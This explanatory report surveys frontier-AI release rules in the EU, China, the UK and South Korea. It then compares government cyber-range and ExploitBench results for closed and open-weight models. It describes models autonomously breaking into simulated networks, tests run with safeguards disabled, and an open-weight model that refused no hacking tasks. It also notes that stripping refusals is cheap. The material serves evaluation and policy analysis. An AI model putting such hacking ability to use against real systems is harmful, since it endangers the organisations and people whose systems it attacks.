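Someone who downloads the model and removes its refusals would almost certainly not take on the provider's duties. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider under the guidelines if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. In this example that means more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

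The Commission could fine the original developer, but, like an American state, it would have trouble collecting from a company that only posts files online.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the duties were binding but the Commission could not enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request documents and information, and to demand access to a model to run its own evaluation.

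*Article 93*, also in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists what the Commission may request next:

- steps to comply with the basic duties
- measures to reduce risk, if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

The third item is subject only to the general condition that a request must be "necessary and appropriate". Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often offer changes to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

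The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, breaks its duties, gives false information or refuses access to a model. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the maximum at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, while California's law allows at most $1 million per violation.

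Older models get more time. Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, does not change the articles on systemic-risk models, the Commission's powers over them or the fines for their providers. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also removes the Commission's power to give codes of practice formal legal approval, so officials now only publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

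The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources. It lets the office inspect the premises of companies that build AI systems, such as chatbots, on their own models, and impose daily penalties on those that obstruct it. These powers are for enforcing the rules on systems, not models, but they apply to many of the same companies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their four safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, had found the office very cooperative before August and thought the requests showed it now expected companies to be ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.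 It still describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice, and keeps its formal powers for when those talks are not enough.

### How the EU responded to Mythos

EU officials were largely left out of discussions about Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April, according to CMS, which cited Politico. The Act's duties already applied to Anthropic for any covered model on the EU market, but the AI Office could not yet compel the company to provide access.

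In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* described further talks on how to make the access secure. Later that month, the US export controls cut off foreign users altogether.

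ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, about five months after Anthropic's first announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Commission would not say whether political pressure had led to the agreement. There is no sign that the Commission used its formal power to demand access. According to Techzine, the EU still lacked the newest version, Mythos 5.1, though AISI reportedly did not have it either. The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

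The Next Web found it unclear what would happen if ENISA discovered a serious problem. The Commission could ask Anthropic to fix it voluntarily. But it can request risk-reducing measures under Article 93 only if its own evaluation under the Act raises concerns, and ENISA's tests, which are run under a separate arrangement, may not count as such an evaluation.

### Restricted and internal models

It is unclear whether the Act covered Mythos Preview. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before companies place them on the market. CMS thought in April that Anthropic could probably rely on an exclusion like this. But Glasswing partners were using the model to secure their own software and were due to pay for it when their free credit ran out. That looks more like commercial supply than research,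 at least for any partner using the model in the EU.

CMS also considered a case where a developer blocks its model in the EU, but someone elsewhere uses it to hack European systems. The Act can apply when people use an AI system's output in the EU, but CMS could not tell whether this rule would cover such a model.

Anthropic's June release made the question less important for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, so Anthropic presumably placed the underlying model on the market when it offered Fable 5 to the European public.

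A model that never leaves the company is harder to classify. Under one recital, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal use, as long as it is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume in-house models are exempt. Andrš cites OpenAI's report on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role.

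An internal model that breaks into another company's servers could well affect people's rights, for instance by accessing their personal data. A model that helps build a company's next commercial model could also be essential to providing a product. But the recital only helps interpret the Act, while the exclusion for research and development is in the Act's binding text, so a company would have good grounds to resist if the Commission tried to regulate a purely experimental model.

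### A binding regime with little enforcement so far

There is a good case that the EU already has binding rules for releasing AI models. A company that puts a systemic-risk model on the European market without evaluating it or reducing its risks breaks the law, even if nobody is harmed. The fines are large enough to matter to the biggest developers, and the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal under a published law instead of using export controls for a purpose they weren't designed for. CMS called the EU's measures the most comprehensive in place when it compared them with American rules in April.

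Little has been documented since then. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

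There is no publicly known case of the Act delaying or stopping a release, whereas the US Commerce Department took two models offline three days after their launch. But the Commission had held these powers for only four months by December, so it is too early to conclude that they don't work. Companies may also be changing their plans during confidential talks.

ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, much sooner than it got access to Mythos. That may be soon enough for a closed model, but it would be too late for an open-weight one.

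## What rules apply in China, the United Kingdom and South Korea?

A company needs clearance from Chinese officials before it offers a general chatbot to the Chinese public, but that rule does not appear to cover publishing a model's weights. Since 16 October 2026, a separate rule has required Chinese companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export certain AI technologies, and at least one company has applied it to open-weight releases. The United Kingdom has one of the strongest government testing bodies but no law that compels developers to cooperate with it. South Korea has binding safety duties for very large models, but the fines are low and the country has delayed imposing them.

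### Clearance for chatbots in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that provide AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, and exclude research and in-house business use. An early draft would have made every provider pass a security assessment before launch. The final version requires one only for services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization", according to Tech Jack Solutions. That category still includes general chatbots, since anyone can ask them about politics.

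The company first assesses its own training data, model and safety measures. It then files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the service and can ask for changes before they issue a filing number. The procedure is called filing, but in practice it works like an approval requirement, the fourth step on the six-step scale.

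*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out what the assessment tests. It lists 29 types of unacceptable content in four groups: political content such as calls to subvert the state, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, and violations of other people's rights. The company must ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 but kept much of its approach.

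The 2024 document tells companies to watch for the use of AI to write malicious software, but sets no test of hacking ability. A chatbot as good at hacking as Mythos could therefore pass the assessment if its answers on the listed topics were acceptable.

### Does publishing weights trigger the assessment?

The procedure apparently does not apply to a developer that only posts model weights for download, because the Interim Measures regulate services that offer generated content to the public. A company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot in China has to go through the procedure for its own service.

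The rule still affects open-weight models indirectly. Developers such as DeepSeek both run chatbots in China and publish weights, so they have good reason to train a model to meet the content rules before doing either. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that some political discipline is built into the weights at release. It also argues that a dissident might need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run one of the most capable models privately. This may help explain why a government that censors chatbots closely lets companies give the weights away.

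Chinese officials also have some power over the sites that host models. According to China Policy, the regulator's recurring campaigns to clean up the internet now extend to open-source communities, and officials can penalise hosts that fail to remove problematic models promptly. This power is of little use against foreign hosts such as Hugging Face. The American and European rules on frontier models contain no equivalent.

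### The export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The existing list, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), has one part for technologies that nobody may export and a longer part for restricted technologies, which need an export licence.

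Two of the proposed items concern hacking directly. The ministries would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The commerce ministry said in a question-and-answer statement carried by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that criminals or other hostile groups could use the malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems.

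Other items cover large models in general. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex item by item, reports that a model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights)
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

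The first condition uses the same number as California's law. The third could catch a model that reaches the frontier cheaply, but it depends on the model's rank, not on how dangerous it is. Once ten better models exist, a developer could export a model with the abilities of Mythos without meeting this condition.

The draft would also ban the export of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would extend to AI agents serving critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs.

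### How the draft treats open weights

Under this draft, Chinese export law would cover weights but treat open releases generously. The controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would basically let companies export as soon as they report. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that future open releases would qualify for these licences, even though the draft restricts models above 2 trillion parameters.

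A developer that wanted to publish a very capable model would therefore formally need a licence, but could expect to get one. The requirement would still matter because officials would learn of the release before the weights were public. If Beijing later decided to block some releases, it would only have to stop granting licences automatically.

The ban on malicious-code technology is harder to interpret. An automatic licence presumably could not override a ban, so a broad reading would stop developers from publishing any model that can write working malware. Most strong programming models can probably do that. But the ministry says the vast majority of AI technology will remain free to export, which fits better with a narrower reading that covers only tools built to create malware. The ministry has not named any models the list would cover.

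The Chinese draft treats closed models in almost the opposite way to the US Commerce Department, which in June treated foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an export. Under the draft, a company could let foreigners use even a restricted model through an API, website or app without an export licence, because the technology would stay in China. Installing the model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export. This distinction would not stop a foreign criminal from misusing a Chinese model online, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that it could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while officials watch transfers of sensitive technology more closely.

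Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. From the draft's first day until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any technology in the draft, according to the official announcement in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). They must describe the technology and its use, the recipient, the destination and the expected value. The announcement does not mention publishing weights among the exports that need registration, but it does include licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and an open-weight model normally comes with a licence that anyone in the world can accept.

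MiniMax, a Chinese developer, evidently read the rule that way. On 23 October it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered several models, some not yet published, for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). A day earlier, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", ChinaTechNews reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

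Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, although those words make it sound like permission. The two companies completed it in less than a week, and exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty therefore belongs on the second step of the scale, notification. The draft would move restricted models to the fourth step, approval, though approval for open releases would be close to a formality.

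### Could Beijing become stricter?

By early July 2026 China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the open-weight developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The October draft is much milder. No published Chinese rule requires developers to withhold a model's weights because it is good at hacking, though officials could have given private instructions.

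Chinese legal scholars have proposed going further. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would file basic open-source technology with a regulator, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help people find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, that would ban the publication of most frontier models.

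The government also has strong reasons to keep releases open. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their chips to run those models. Government offices, banks and the military can run the models offline on secret data without depending on a foreign supplier. Publishing weights also helps Chinese companies win foreign customers who would not trust their online services.

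Security worries had not outweighed these benefits by the summer. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, a day early. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released openly. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in October, while the ministries were proposing their controls on AI hacking tools, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

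### What Chinese developers say about testing

Without a legal test of hacking ability, much depends on what developers do voluntarily. Moonshot reported in 2025 that it had used an automated tool to send an earlier model, Kimi K2, harmful requests, including requests for help with crime, and had compared its answers with those of other open models. The same year, DeepSeek published a safety assessment of its R1 model in *Nature*, rating the model's safety as moderate on its own and higher with an external filter. DeepSeek also acknowledged that users could retrain a public model to weaken its protections.

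Both exercises mainly measured whether a model refused or gave a harmful answer. Such results are useful for judging a chatbot, but they are weak evidence of what an open-weight model can do once users remove its safeguards.

Z.ai made a broader promise when it signed the voluntary Seoul commitments of May 2024, under which companies agreed to set limits for severe risks and not to release a model if they could not stay within them. A senior engineer at the company told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security. The United States has the computing power, but it already has stronger models. This may be right about the threat to the Chinese state, but a criminal gang with a few rented servers can do a lot of damage to a hospital or a small company.

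### The United Kingdom: testing without legal powers

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 and has given it the staff and computing power to test frontier models for hacking and other dangerous abilities. But no statute requires developers to give AISI a model before release or to wait for its results, and no official can block a release because AISI finds a model dangerous. AISI depends on agreements with companies for access to models, so it had no legal power to demand Mythos 5.1, which it reportedly still lacked in September.

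AISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, since anyone can download the weights. But once the weights are public, AISI can only warn defenders about what the model can do.

The UK government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation to regulate developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. A private member's bill in the House of Lords would create an AI regulator, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

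Other British laws apply to misuse. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes it a crime to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that the developer of a general-purpose model believed this, and the law provides no way to review a model before release. The United Kingdom therefore reaches the third step of the scale, testing, only through voluntary cooperation.

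This arrangement is defensible because companies may share more with a body that cannot punish them, and AISI can change its tests without waiting for Parliament. Its weakness is that a company can stop cooperating when it has the most to hide.

### South Korea: binding duties, small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations that meet further criteria on how advanced and risky they are. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

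This puts the law on the second step, notification. The developer does not need the ministry's agreement before a release. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. The government announced a grace period of at least a year, so fines will not start before January 2027.

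The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The EU exempts less powerful open-weight models from some of its rules, but the Act has no general exemption for open-weight models. A Chinese developer above the threshold could therefore owe the same reports as a Korean one. A fine of this size would hardly influence a large developer, so the law's effect probably depends on whether companies want to stay on good terms with the ministry.

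### The jurisdictions compared

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. "Step" refers to the six-step scale: disclose, notify, submit to testing, obtain approval, be blocked, be recalled.

| Jurisdiction | Closed models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Voluntary testing (step 3). Officials used export controls to force a recall (step 6) in June 2026 | Outside the voluntary framework. Export controls might block weights before publication (step 5), but probably not afterwards |
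| California, and New York from January 2027 | Large developers publish safety policies and report incidents (steps 1 and 2) | The same duties, if the developer and model meet the thresholds |
| European Union | Developers of systemic-risk models notify the Commission and test the models themselves (step 2). The Commission can demand access for its own tests (step 3) and request withdrawal or recall (step 6) | The same for systemic-risk models, but a recall cannot reach downloaded copies |
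| China | Assessment and filing before a general chatbot opens to the Chinese public, in practice an approval (step 4). The draft export rules exempt online access from abroad | Registration before export of listed technologies (step 2). The draft would require a licence (step 4), automatic for open releases, and ban some exports |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by AISI (step 3), with no power to block a release | AISI can test published weights without permission but cannot withdraw them |
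| South Korea | Developers of very large models report on their risk management (step 2). The ministry can order them to correct violations | The same duties, with no means of recovering copies |

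## How soon did other developers match Mythos in hacking tests?

OpenAI came close to matching Claude Mythos Preview about three weeks after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Developers of open-weight models took longer. On 8 December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro roughly four and a half months after Mythos 5 and six and a half months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. AISI did not test whether K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos at turning software flaws into working attacks, one of the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

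### How the tests work

AISI measures individual skills with a suite of 96 short exercises, which it calls narrow tasks. In each one, the model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. Security professionals practise on similar "capture the flag" exercises. AISI uses 70 of the tasks to compare models over time, and sorts them by how much experience a person would typically need.

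| Level | Typical experience needed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | One to three years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | Ten years or more | 8 |

When AISI compared open and closed models in July, it gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a cap that works much like a time limit.

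These tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models' abilities. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

AISI's best-known test of whole attacks is The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range with about 20 machines that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and reports how many succeeded and how many steps the model completed on average. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. A model that averages 16 steps has therefore probably done less than half the work.

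ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw, so it does not have to find the flaws itself. According to Epoch AI, the scoring has 16 levels, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. Models get partial credit for the lower levels, so they can earn a respectable score without producing a complete attack.

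### How OpenAI caught up

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI could not tell whether it was bad at attacking such equipment.

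AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10, the same as its first result for Mythos Preview. The difference hardly matters, since a model slightly better or slightly worse than Mythos Preview could easily get either result.

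Within weeks, OpenAI matched the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first, but Anthropic's partners were using a stronger one. When AISI tested it, the stronger version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. On Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, it led GPT-5.5 by the equivalent of four to five months of normal progress, although the margins of error overlap.

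OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in three weeks, so it must have been working on the model well before Anthropic announced Mythos. The short gap is evidence that the two companies were at a similar level in the spring, but it is weak evidence of how fast a developer can reproduce a capability after a rival reveals it.

By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the two most capable had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing bodies.

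AISI had meanwhile started building harder ranges. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no weak path planted for the model to find, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy range in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and typically needed about 43 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 and typically needed about 15. Both models tested ideas by experiment and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote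 that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

Mythos 5 failed all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, so OpenAI went from slightly behind to clearly ahead on this test within a few months.

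The size of that lead is uncertain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit what ordinary customers can do with the OpenAI models. Anthropic has released stronger models since June, and AISI says only that it expects to test other companies' frontier models. The results therefore can't show which company is ahead today.

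### The gap for open-weight models in July

AISI first published an estimate of the open-weight lag in July 2026. It measures the lag by matching a new open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases.

The strongest open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On the narrow tasks, it performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI used these two comparisons to estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind.

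That estimate is for the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading closed models for hacking even at release. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind at carrying out whole attacks.

AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. But the older figure comes from internal tests, which outsiders can't examine as closely as the July results. AISI also considered its range results weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks, because it had only a few ranges. When a model stalls partway through a range, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has failed to stick to a long plan.

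Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In February, it estimated that the length of tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind, about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat this trend by a wide margin, so AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump.

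### Kimi K3: well behind, but only by months

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. UK AISI and CAISI judged it better than GLM-5.2 but "significantly below" the leading US models. The table compares results on The Last Ones.

| Model | Released or announced | Attempts that succeeded | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (closed) | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
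| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models in the joint assessment (closed) | By mid-2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 averaged one more step than Opus 4.6, from February, and five fewer than the early Mythos Preview, from April, so its lag on this test was between three and just over five months. The two testing bodies could still fairly call it far behind the leaders, because the closed models had improved so much in the spring. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once, a little over three months after the first model to do so, but the leaders completed it far more reliably.

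The gap was wider on ExploitBench. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 made some progress towards attacking a browser but did not complete an attack. It did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20.

CAISI also places models on a single scale of hacking ability, where a difference of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points lower would solve it about one time in eleven. The scores of both American and Chinese models have risen since early 2025, with the Chinese models consistently behind. Kimi K3's score is less certain than the others' because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited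 which tests the two bodies could run.

The security company Irregular reached similar conclusions with its own tests. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks. On Irregular's harder set, FrontierCyber, it made progress but produced no confirmed solution. The model may have been improving faster at organising attacks than at exploiting difficult flaws. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot's training could explain this unevenness.

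### Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 on three ranges

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI compared it with Mythos 5 on three new ranges, all with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level.

The easiest of the three ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software and other basic protections. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside the network with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack, and the machines inside are better protected. The third is Zero Energy. Faisal gives the results.

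| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts; averaged step 20 of 23 | Succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts; averaged step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts | Never succeeded; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | Failed all 12 attempts | Failed all 12 attempts |

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the same results for Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's service, and the model did not refuse any tasks.

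The comparison leaves out exploit development, the skill on which Kimi K3 had done worst. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have improved here too, since models that got better at whole attacks in AISI's spring tests also got better at individual skills. But a model can succeed on a range by using weaknesses that are relatively easy to exploit. So there is good evidence that an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos 5 at attacking small company networks, but without a result on ExploitBench or a similar test, there is no comparable evidence for building attacks on well-protected software such as a browser.

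### How long was the lag?

The answer depends on the starting date. Faisal puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's release about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which means late October. The table shows the time from each of three starting dates to that release and to November, when people could first download the weights.

| Starting date | Months until Kimi K3.1 Pro's release | Months until its weights were public |
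|---|---|---|
| 24 February: Anthropic's staff start using an early Mythos | About 8 | 8 to 9 |
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 6½ | 7 to 8 |
| 9 June: Anthropic releases Mythos 5 | About 4½ | 5 to 6 |

Counting from June gives the most direct comparison, because AISI tested Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same cyber ranges. It also gives the shortest lag, four and a half months. That is near the bottom of AISI's range of four to seven months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

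The April date is better for judging how long the withheld capability stayed out of open-weight models. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview at hacking, so a model that matches Mythos 5 has probably matched Mythos Preview too. This is an inference, because AISI has not published results for Mythos Preview on the new ranges. Kimi K3 clearly had not reached that level in July, so the first open-weight match probably came between July and October. Another open-weight model could have reached it before Kimi K3.1 Pro without AISI reporting it, so six and a half months is more likely too long than too short.

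The February date shows how long a developer may have a capability before anyone outside the company can prepare for it. But the model that Anthropic's staff used in February was an early version, probably weaker than the one partners received. Moonshot's staff presumably also used Kimi K3.1 Pro before its release, so the lag between internal use at the two companies would be shorter than eight months.

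The choice of end date matters less for this model than it might for others, because Moonshot published the weights within weeks. Anyone who wants to run a model privately or retrain it has to wait for the weights. If a developer kept its best model on its own service for half a year, the two columns would differ much more.

The July estimate also proved more accurate as a forecast than AISI had been willing to promise. Four to seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview was early August to early November, and for Mythos 5 it was early October to early January. Kimi K3.1 Pro's October release falls within both periods. One model is limited evidence, but it was a demanding test because the spring jump had been so large. Axios wrote in May that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. That was true of closed rivals, whose developers could still apply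 safeguards, but the head start over open-weight models lasted about as long as the earlier pattern predicted.

### How reliable are these estimates?

A few more successes or failures could change the comparison between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. When a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 2 of 10, from about 3% to 56%. The average number of steps is more informative and also shows the two models close together, but AISI acknowledges that it can't rule out modest differences. If Mythos 5 is somewhat better, Kimi K3.1 Pro is matching a slightly older model, and the lag is longer than it looks.

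A model that failed all 12 attempts on Zero Energy might still succeed occasionally. If it succeeded one time in ten, it would fail all 12 attempts more than a quarter of the time. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, and that difference is far too large to be chance.

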